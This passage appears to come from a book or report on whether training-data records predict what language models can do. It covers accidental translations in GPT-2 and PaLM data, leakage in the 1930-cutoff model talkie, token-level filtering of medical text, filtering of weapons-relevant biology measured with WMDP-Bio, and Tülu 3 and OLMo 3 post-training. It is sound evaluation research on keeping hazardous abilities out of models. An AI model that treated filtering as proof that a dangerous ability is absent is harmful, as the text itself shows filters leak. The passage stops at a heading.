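GPT-2's ability to translate French surprised Radford and colleagues, so they ran a language detector over the training text. It found 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025 percent of the total, which was about 500 times less than the French corpora other researchers were using for translation. Some of the French was in English articles that quoted a phrase and then translated it. One speaker, for instance, disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French "parfum". A filter that removes French pages will keep an article like that, and the article is more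 useful for learning to translate than a page of pure French because it also gives the meaning. Nobody trained a second GPT-2 without the French text to test whether it explained the ability, but it was the model's only known source of French apart from the examples in the prompt.

Other "English" corpora also contain text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, used a classifier to identify the language of each line in six of them. They estimated that C4 contained about 406 million tokens in other languages, even though its developers had filtered it for English. They also found Latin, which is relevant to Huyen's example. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, had trained on about 28 billion tokens of English and roughly 34,500 of Latin. That may have been too little Latin to be much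 use. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a small classifier to label Latin words as nouns, verbs and so on from RoBERTa's internal activity, it got at most 92.5 percent right, compared with 94.9 percent for giving every word its most common label.

### Searching PaLM's training data

PaLM, which Google described in 2022, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. It translated surprisingly well, although Google had not deliberately given it any translations to learn from. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, suspected that it had read some by accident. They searched the training data for text that combined English with any of 44 other languages:

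1. They split the training text wherever one document ended and another began, which gave pieces of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. A program labeled the language of every token. A piece counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row from another language. (For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, they counted characters.)
3. They read 100 of the English–French pieces to see what the program had caught.
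4. In every bilingual piece, they converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, whatever its language. They matched each sentence in the less common language with the closest one in the other, and kept the pair if the two were close enough and similar in length.

Reading the sample showed that only 20 of the 100 pieces of bilingual text contained translations. Another 20 had looser connections between the languages, such as an English essay that paraphrased a French novel. In 55, the languages had little to do with each other or alternated in a conversation, and the other five were mistakes.

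Bilingual pieces made up 1.4 percent of the training data, and 0.34 percent of all pieces contained at least one translated sentence. These yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs, covering all 44 languages. French had 6.6 million and Gujarati about 5,300. The true number must be higher, since the search excluded translations of single words and any pair that didn't involve English.

To check that the pairs were real translations, Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French pairs. It scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

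### Training without the translations

Finding translations in the corpus doesn't prove that PaLM learned from them. Briakou and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on samples of the same data, removing one kind of text at a time and replacing it with other text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

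| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text containing translations made up only 0.5 percent of the training examples, but removing it reduced the smaller model's score by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than two points. With five examples in the prompt, the smaller model lost 5.9 points and the larger one lost 3.0. Larger models may be better at learning from weaker clues, such as a French article and an English one about the same event.

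The experiment supports the conclusion that accidental translations explain part of PaLM's ability to translate and matter most in small models. It doesn't show that PaLM could translate only because of the 30 million pairs, since PaLM was almost 70 times the size of the larger test model and nobody has retrained it without those pairs.

### Two corpora with the same languages

A summary of PaLM's training data by language would have shown how much English and French it contained, but not that some of the French was a translation of the English next to it. The amount of text in a language had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of translation pairs, but an evaluator could use that relationship only after someone had found and counted the pairs.

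A newer experiment compares corpora that such a summary could hardly tell apart. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined 60 billion tokens of English web text with 60 billion of French, German or Spanish. They then made a second version of each corpus without the bilingual documents, which were about 2 percent of the total. To find candidates, they estimated the share *p* of each document that was in English and calculated

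*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

*H* is zero for a document in one language and largest for an even split. Documents with an *H* above 0.1 went to a language model for closer inspection. With natural logarithms, *H* is 0.20 for a page that is 5 percent French, which makes it a candidate, and 0.06 for a page that is 1 percent French, which is below the threshold. An English article with one French phrase, like those in GPT-2's data, would probably have stayed in.

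Shao and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on each version. They also tried restoring only the translations, or only the documents that mix languages without translating between them.

| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| No bilingual documents except translations | 20.2 |
| No bilingual documents except mixed-language text | 12.4 |

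Translations were about 14 percent of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3 percent of the corpus. They included thesis abstracts in two languages, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings. When asked to translate from English into German, the German model trained without any bilingual documents wrote German only 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the model trained on everything.

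Other abilities hardly changed. Scores for common sense and reasoning in each language stayed about the same. On two tests that put the question and the passage in different languages, one score fell by three points and the other rose slightly. So a criterion such as "handles French" is too broad, because a model can read French and reason about it without being able to translate it, and the amount of French in the corpus isn't enough to tell these abilities apart. The models were small and the languages were closely related European ones, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or for a language like Thai.

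### Hidden text, related languages and the prompt

When a model can use a language that its developer didn't document, it may have learned the language from text that nobody noticed in its training data. For RoBERTa, Blevins and Zettlemoyer compared this explanation with another, that the language is similar to English. Across about 50 languages, the larger RoBERTa's score for labeling words had a correlation of 0.67 with the amount of training text in the language and 0.30 with its grammatical similarity to English. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and T5, probably because their tokenizers couldn't represent some scripts.

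A model might also translate through transfer, much as a person who reads Spanish can make sense of a Portuguese menu. The English-only model with 8 billion parameters fits this explanation, because the languages it could translate all used the Latin alphabet and so share many word forms with English. However, the filter had surely missed some French and German, and Briakou and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of that text from the effect of transfer.

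The absence claim held in one recent case, at least for a small model. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, trained a model with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and tested it in Finnish, which uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to English. Its performance was negligible, as an evaluator might have predicted from the training data.

Models can also transfer skills between languages they know unequally well. OLMo 3's developers kept only web pages that contained English, while the first Apertus models trained on more than 1,000 languages. Xu and colleagues compared finished versions of similar size:

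| Test | OLMo 3 7B | Apertus 1.0 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 48.5 | 47.0 |
| Following instructions in several languages (Multi-IF) | 70.5 | 66.8 |
| Academic questions in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 46.4 | 55.5 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE-44) | 38.4 | 54.1 |

Judging by the data record, Apertus would have been expected to win clearly on all four. OLMo 3 did slightly better on the first two, perhaps because it had learned more mathematics and instruction following in English and needed only a modest grasp of the other languages to use them. Its post-training may also have included some of those languages. The record predicted the results better where the questions depended more on knowledge.

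Instruction data can also make up for some missing pretraining. Chinese isn't among the 20 languages listed in Meta's documentation for Llama 1. In *LLaMA Beyond English*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 1 with a version trained on 100 billion more tokens, mostly to improve its Chinese. They fine-tuned both on Chinese instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers for accuracy from 0 to 3. After 1,000 examples, Llama 1 scored 0.48 and the other model 1.41. After 950,000, the scores were 1.78 and 1.89. By then the additional pretraining made little difference to accuracy, although 950,000 examples are themselves a lot of Chinese text.

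The prompt can also supply part of the ability, and an evaluator can measure this by running a test with and without the added text. Briakou and colleagues tested the full PaLM model on translation from English into all 44 languages, using chrF, a score like BLEU that compares sequences of characters. With the usual prompt, which names the language in English, PaLM averaged 31.1. Adding five example translations raised the average to 50.3, but naming the language in its own script or spelling, with no examples, raised it to 45.0. Most of the benefit of the examples therefore seems to have come from showing PaLM which language to write, rather than from teaching it anything about that language.

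Examples in a prompt can't replace the training text. When the English-only model with 8 billion parameters translated into French, German, Spanish and Italian, five examples raised its chrF score from 17.9 to 25.8. For the model trained on the full sample, the score rose from 21.5 to 47.7. Five examples contain too few words to teach a language. A long dictionary or grammar in the prompt could do more, so a museum that plans to give its guide a Latin dictionary should test the guide with the dictionary.

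### Which languages need a test

A language missing from the training data record may still need a test if people will use it. Testing matters for safety as well as quality, because a model that can answer in a language its developer doesn't support, as Llama 3 may, can also give bad advice in it. If the corpus is open, an evaluator can search it for the language first, but should look for short quotations and translations as well as whole pages. Trying a few sentences on the model is usually quicker when the corpus is closed.

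A language listed in the training data may need testing just as much as an unlisted one. PaLM's training data included more than 11 million pieces of Arabic text, but when Briakou and colleagues asked for Arabic translations using the usual English label, the model wrote Arabic only 39 percent of the time. With the label in Arabic, it did so 99 percent of the time, and its chrF score rose from 20.0 to 50.9. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have decided that PaLM needed more Arabic data.

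A list of languages can also hide differences within a language. With their first models, the Apertus developers published a collection of text in Romansh, a Swiss national language with six distinct varieties. According to Xu and colleagues, Apertus 1.0 translated German into Romansh better than comparable models but had trouble keeping to one variety. A school that teaches in one variety would have to include that variety in its criterion.

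A good score for one version of a model also doesn't guarantee a good score for the next. Between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, the smaller model's English-to-Filipino chrF score fell from 60.2 to 47.5, while scores for most other language pairs changed by less than two points. Someone who retested only the largest languages would have missed this drop.

Tests are often weakest in the languages with the least data. Many are translations of English tests, and Kytöniemi and colleagues found that a model trained on Finnish translated from English beat models trained on text written by Finns. They suspect the translated tests favored that model because they shared stylistic quirks with its training text. A bank in Helsinki would learn more from questions its customers had asked in Finnish than from a translated test.

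Automatic grading is less reliable in these languages too. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared ten language models' grades with human grades for texts in seven languages. Most of the models agreed with people less in Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu than in English. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.77 in English and 0.67 in Telugu. Newer models may grade better, but an evaluator who tests a language because the record contains little of it should have speakers of that language check at least a sample of the grades.

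## Models trained without modern text or without medicine

In the translation studies, researchers assumed that a model had read no French, or no translations, and then found some in its training data. A better test of the absence claim is to withhold a domain, train a model on everything else and see what it can do. Researchers have done this with text written after 1930, with medicine, and with biology that might help someone make a weapon.

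### A model of 1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model they released in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are in the public domain in the United States.

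The developers also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. According to their listing, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the two models have the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation. The training text is therefore the main difference between them, so comparing them isolates its effect much better than any comparison among the 92 models Liu and colleagues studied.

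On tests of language understanding and numeracy, talkie did about as well as its twin. It did worse on tests of knowledge, but the gap shrank by roughly half when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, as a question about who first walked on the Moon would be.

An evaluator can use a data record to find out when the training text ends, then set aside questions that the text couldn't have answered. The score on the remaining questions measures how well the model learned what was there. Whether to make this correction depends on the purpose of the test. It helps a researcher comparing old books with web pages as training material, but a school that wants a tutor for twentieth-century history needs the uncorrected score, because its pupils will ask about events missing from the training text, such as the Moon landings.

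Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap, which the cutoff doesn't explain, is partly due to the mix of subjects in old texts and to poor transcription. Everything in the corpus was originally on paper, and the software that converts scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In one experiment, models trained on machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. A breakdown of the corpus by subject would look much the same for all three versions.

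In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared talkie with other historical models, including their own TypewriterLM. The table shows some of their results on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag. Random guessing gives about 25 percent on both.

| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3 | 25.9 |
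| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | Up to 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 65.9 |

A low score from one small model is weak evidence that its training data lacked something. The small model in the first row, trained on old books, scored low on HellaSwag, which measures everyday common sense. But talkie, a much larger model trained on old text, got about half of the questions right. Luo and colleagues add that modern benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a historical model reasons badly or is just unfamiliar with modern language and situations.

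Training data can also indicate where a model should be strong. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, partly by comparing the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer with those it assigns to the alternatives. On this measure, talkie's base model did best in every category, as its training data would suggest. Models trained mostly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance, because they can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in period style.

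### Python from examples in the prompt

Python dates from 1991, so it should be missing from talkie's training data. Levine and colleagues tested several pairs of historical and modern models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, allowed the models 100 attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt worked.

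The historical models solved far fewer problems than their twins, which were trained on web text that included code. But they solved some, and slowly improved with scale. All their correct programs were either very simple, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message with a shift cipher, adding 5 to each letter's number. The model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed the plus sign to a minus sign, which is correct. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It is also what a model might produce by varying a program it had just read, and 100 attempts leave plenty of room for luck. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

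1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So the scores show that the models can sometimes write a correct program, but nobody should rely on them to do it.

Taken literally, the absence claim is false here, because a model that had presumably never read Python in training wrote working Python. The prompt supplied the missing domain, but users often put examples in prompts, so a rule that considers only the training data will be wrong about some of what they can get a model to do. The absence claim still did well as a practical forecast, because a company that rejected talkie as a programmer without testing it would have made the right decision.

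### Roosevelt after the cutoff

Keeping later text out of the corpus proved difficult. A library may record the wrong date for a modern document, and an old book may come with a recent introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a classifier that looked for telltale sequences of words and removed documents that seemed too modern, but it missed some. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

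In one published exchange, talkie correctly named Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several of his laws. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so a model might conceivably have guessed his name, but it couldn't have guessed the laws. The answer dated two laws to 1935, although Congress had passed them in 1933. Leaked knowledge can be patchy, so a model that gets one question about a withheld domain wrong may still get the next one right.

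Luo and colleagues found other modern traces in historical text, such as library stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses. They mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Modern influence can also come in through post-training. To teach talkie to hold a conversation, Levine and colleagues first used examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting its example answers to words from a source passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A record of only the pretraining data would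 not show this difference between the two models.

One way to check a cutoff without asking questions is to measure how much descriptions of events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂(*P*) / *B*

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the whole description, and *B* is the length of the description in bytes (roughly, characters). If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured surprise for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. It rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, historical models had higher surprise for events after their cutoffs, while surprise for the modern Llama 3.1 8B varied little with the date of the event.

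The average can hide individual leaks, since the 13-billion-parameter model that predicted text from later decades less well also contains information about the United Nations. Luo and colleagues therefore tested historical models on 1,744 separate events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage.

### Filtering medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether developers could keep a dangerous ability out of a model by filtering its training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

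The usual way to remove a subject from training data is to delete whole documents. This works badly when the subject is scattered across many documents, as medicine was in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. About 23 percent of the documents had no medical tokens, and 37 percent were more than a tenth medical. The other 40 percent or so contained a little medicine, and a model can learn from such fragments, as GPT-2 did from French phrases in English articles. Deleting documents also removes text on other subjects. A document classifier marked 18 percent of the collection as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

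Rathi and Radford therefore labeled individual tokens:

1. They started with Gemma 2 9B, an existing Google model, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content. Other language models wrote descriptions of the features and picked out the medical ones, which left 600.
2. In a sample of documents, they labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded very strongly to it, at four standard deviations or more above their average.
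3. They extended the label to neighboring tokens if at least one medical feature was active there, and repeated this until nothing changed. This lets the label cover a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of the last word alone.
4. Running Gemma on the entire corpus would have cost too much, so they used the labeled sample to train a much smaller classifier. It takes account of the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" could refer to a disease or to computer security.

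On held-out web pages, the small classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 against the labels from the first three steps. Those labels also contained errors, so some medical text certainly remained in the corpus.

The researchers then tried two ways to stop a model from learning the labeled tokens. In loss masking, the model still processes the medical tokens as context, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. Training works to reduce

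*L* = −Σ (1 − *m*ₜ) log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 1 if that token is medical and 0 if it isn't. Every medical token therefore drops out of the sum. The second method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Take the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter after lunch". With loss masking, the model can use the medical phrase to help predict "after lunch". With removal, it finds a row of placeholders there. Removal withholds more medicine, but leaves gaps in the context.

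The result also depends on what counts as medicine. Rathi and Radford designed their filter to remove text on symptoms, treatments, physiology, disease and the pharmaceutical industry, but to keep text on psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. An evaluator told only that the model had trained "without medicine" might wrongly skip a test on depression or pregnancy.

### Near chance on the exams

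Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They tested only the largest models on exam questions, because the smaller ones scored too low even when trained on unfiltered data. The filtered models scored near chance on MedQA and on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on other academic subjects, although token filtering slightly reduced the biology score.

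Document filtering also brought scores on MedQA and the medical part of MMLU close to chance. The token-filtered models scored lower still on both, and about the same as the document-filtered model on the subjects that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained their own models of up to about a billion parameters on the same collection. Both kinds of filtering made the models worse at medicine and, to a lesser extent, at biology. Token filtering had the larger effect on medicine. They warn that a model can keep learning about a withheld domain even when developers select the data carefully, because nobody can identify every document that contributes to an ability.

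These results are good evidence for a modest version of the absence claim. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, and removing the medical text eliminated most of the filtered models' medical ability. Kandpal and colleagues found a similar effect when they deleted facts, and the filtering experiments extend that finding to a whole subject. The general claim still needs limits on what else the model can read and on model size, since none of these medical models had more than 1.8 billion parameters.

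The models also gave medical advice despite their low exam scores. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned them for conversation and asked them common health questions. According to another language model that graded the answers, token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers by a factor of ten or more. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with removal recommended regular lung cleaning. The model trained with document filtering described a cold as the temperature falling below 40°F.

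A developer who wanted a model without medical expertise might judge the filter a success from the exam scores. A pharmacy using the same model on its website would have a serious problem, because customers would still ask about their symptoms and get fluent nonsense. The pharmacy needs a different criterion, such as whether the model says it doesn't know and sends the customer to a doctor, and a list of removed documents can't show that.

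Developers can still teach a filtered model to decline health questions. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with removal declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering had trouble telling health questions from ordinary ones and declined many of both. Rathi and Radford suggest that the first model had an easier task because it only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't.

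### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The most quoted number from this work is a slowdown of more than 7,000 times for the largest model with token removal. It has nothing to do with how fast the model runs. Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's error in predicting medical articles, then estimated how much training computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model would need

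A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Under the usual rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, the number of parameters and the number of tokens both grow with the square root of the computation. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so in medicine the 1.8-billion-parameter filtered model was roughly equal to an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main experiment, so the exact figure depends on how the trend continues at smaller sizes.

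Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. By the same calculation, the filtered model matched an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters in medical ability. Two developers could both report that they had filtered out medicine, even if their models differed greatly in medical ability.

The slowdown grew with model size for both methods, so filtering became more effective in larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford caution that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples that a search tool adds to its prompt.

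In a separate experiment with models of up to 521 million parameters, the researchers also tested starting the filter partway through training. Waiting until 40 percent of training was over made the filter about ten times less effective. An evaluator needs to know when a developer started filtering the data as well as how much data the developer removed.

### Hazardous biology with the book closed and open

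Some developers filter training data so that a model will lack a dangerous ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who work mainly at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They targeted biology related to biological weapons and measured the models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself.

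The strong filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a long list of technical vocabulary. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main pretraining data, or about 35 million, and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage. In the final stage, a classifier checked the documents with listed terms, so the weak filter removed only 4.96 percent. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, with other text replacing what the filters removed.

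These percentages overstate how much of the training data was hazardous. When O'Brien and colleagues tried the list on a labeled test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged weren't relevant. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. Guessing gives 25 percent.

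| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, questions that models can guess | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| WMDP-Bio, remaining questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, without a list of options | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The second row exists because many of the questions can be answered from the answer choices alone. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the possible answers without the question, and all three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on the full benchmark. Part of the strongly filtered model's 40 percent score on all the questions came from skill at multiple-choice tests, so an evaluator who saw only that score might overestimate how much hazardous knowledge the model had.

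For the fourth row, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers without showing it the list of options, and left out questions that make no sense without the list. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing under these conditions. They did better than chance on the remaining multiple-choice questions, perhaps because comparing the options helped them rule some out.

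A filter might also lower a score by removing practice with the test format, the problem that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points on the harder-to-guess questions, and a gap of almost 10 points remained, so the filtered model's low score seems to reflect missing knowledge.

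The results were different when the models could consult a source. O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had a language model write a question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. In the "open-book" test, the prompt included the abstract, and both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. The filter had removed the facts but left the ability to read a scientific text and use the information in it.

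This resembles talkie's Python results, where examples in the prompt made up for some of what the training data lacked. It matters more in biology because many products now let a model search the web. An open-book test with easy questions is still much less demanding than planning an experiment. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if the information is that easy to find, a person could find it without a model, so the model might add little danger. But they conclude that filtering needs other safeguards alongside it.

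Filtered models also learned the withheld knowledge much more slowly during retraining than models given safeguards only after pretraining, but they could still learn it.

Filtering training data seems to prevent models from learning some things better than others. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with other researchers' attempts to remove toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behavior. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can learn to be rude without specialist documents. If they are right, even a perfect list of removed documents would give an evaluator little reason to expect the model to behave well.

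### Why a filter doesn't replace a safety test

If a developer filtered a subject out of the training data, evaluators should lower their estimate of how well the model will do in it. For a harmless subject such as cricket, that may be reason enough not to test it, because little harm would result if the model knew more than expected.

Dangerous subjects are different because of the cost of being wrong. Suppose an evaluator would have put the chance of a dangerous ability at 20 percent without a filter and puts it at 2 percent with one. Suppose also that releasing such a model unnoticed would do 1,000 times as much damage as the test costs. The expected damage from skipping the test is then

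0.02 × 1,000 = 20

times the cost of the test. If the test reliably finds the problem and the developer acts on the result, it is worth running until the chance falls below 1 in 1,000. The numbers are invented, but a filter would have to be extremely reliable to justify skipping the test, and the filters in these experiments all let something through.

The estimate of 2 percent would have to come from testing. O'Brien and colleagues know that their filter worked because they tested the models, and Levine and colleagues found out about Roosevelt from talkie's answers. A developer who skips the test because the data was filtered is relying on a filter that nobody has checked in that model.

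If the product can search the web or read uploaded papers, the evaluator should ask the hazardous questions both with and without those tools, and leave out questions whose answers models can guess from the options.

A low score is easiest to interpret when the filtered model can be compared with an unfiltered model of the same design. O'Brien and colleagues trained both, so they could measure their filter's effect. An outside evaluator usually gets only the filtered model and can't tell from a low score whether the filter worked or the model is generally weak. If weakness explains the score, the developer's next, more capable model may not score low, even with the same filter.

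## Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen: what instruction data and reinforcement learning add

Most of the evidence so far concerns pretraining text, but the models people use have also had post-training. Instruction data looks like a better source of criteria because each example pairs a request with a response. While a web page about kidney disease could help with many tasks, a request to summarize a kidney patient's notes in two sentences describes one, and the response shows what the developer considers good work.

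### Tülu 3: from skills to data

The Allen Institute for AI explained in detail how it chose such examples for Tülu 3, a family of models it post-trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released in November 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed Tülu 3.

The team first listed the skills it wanted the model to have: knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, general chat and safety. It chose tests for each skill, then looked for public data that would raise the scores. Where it found too little, it had language models write new requests in the voices of many invented people, for variety. It tried out data for individual skills before combining everything into a mix of about 940,000 examples.

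Training had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the examples. The second was direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more probable and the worse one less so. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model receives a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct.

As with Llama 3's data mix, an evaluator who worked backward from this data would mostly learn what the developer had planned. That helps when a developer publishes its instruction data but not its aims, though it can't reveal abilities the developer never considered.

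The team knew that it might fit the data to its tests, so it divided the tests into two groups. It used scores on the development tests to guide its choices and didn't look at scores on the unseen tests until it had finished. Many of the unseen tests measured the same skill as a development test in a different way. For example, DeepMind Math was the unseen counterpart to MATH. The team also searched the training data for passages that overlapped with test questions and removed many of those passages.

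The split was especially useful for testing whether models follow precise instructions. The development test, IFEval, contains requests that a program can check, such as answering without commas. For the unseen test, the team wrote other kinds of checkable request, and models that did well on IFEval did much worse on these. An evaluator who found IFEval-style examples in the instruction data and chose IFEval as the test would have missed this weakness.

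### OLMo 3 on familiar and less familiar tests

The same institute used a similar plan for OLMo 3. Ettinger and colleagues built Dolci, a collection of post-training data aimed at named abilities such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. They used it to train three kinds of model from the base model. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly and can call other software, and RL-Zero was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

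*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3. Instruct was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million examples, which included function calls but left out the written reasoning. Think's reinforcement learning used about 105,000 prompts. RL-Zero comes in separate versions for mathematics, code, precise instructions and a general mix.

All these models have the same pretraining record. As with tool use in Llama 3, only the post-training data would give a tester reason to test Instruct on function calls or to check how long Think takes to answer.

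The published results for the later 3.1 version of the 32-billion-parameter model include two pairs of tests that allow a comparison like Tülu 3's. The first pair is AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which are editions of the same competition. The second pair is IFEval and IFBench. The institute built IFBench in 2025, and it tests whether models follow kinds of precise instructions that IFEval doesn't contain.

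| Test | OLMo 2 32B Instruct | OLMo 3.1 32B Think | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 80.6 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.9 | 78.1 | 13.4 | 70.9 |
| IFEval | 85.8 | 93.8 | 81.9 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 36.4 | 68.1 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 37.2 | 30.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 |

OLMo 3.1 lost 2.5 points between the two AIME exams, while Qwen 3 lost almost 10. The four models are within 12 points of each other on IFEval, but OLMo 3.1 leads by more than 30 on IFBench. Its training on precise instructions therefore seems to have carried over to unfamiliar ones. That evidence would be stronger if another organization had written IFBench, since the institute that wrote it knew what kind of instruction it wanted its models to follow.

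We can't tell from the table how much of OLMo 3.1's progress came from post-training, because its pretraining and midtraining also differed from OLMo 2's. Across the ten models that Ettinger and colleagues compared, scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 0.1 to 78.8, but scores on PopQA, which tests little-known facts, ranged only from 26.7 to 37.2. OLMo 2 had the best PopQA score and one of the worst AIME scores. Training a model to reason apparently doesn't teach it obscure facts, so an evaluator who wants to test for them still has reason to look at the pretraining text.

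### Sorting instructions by ability

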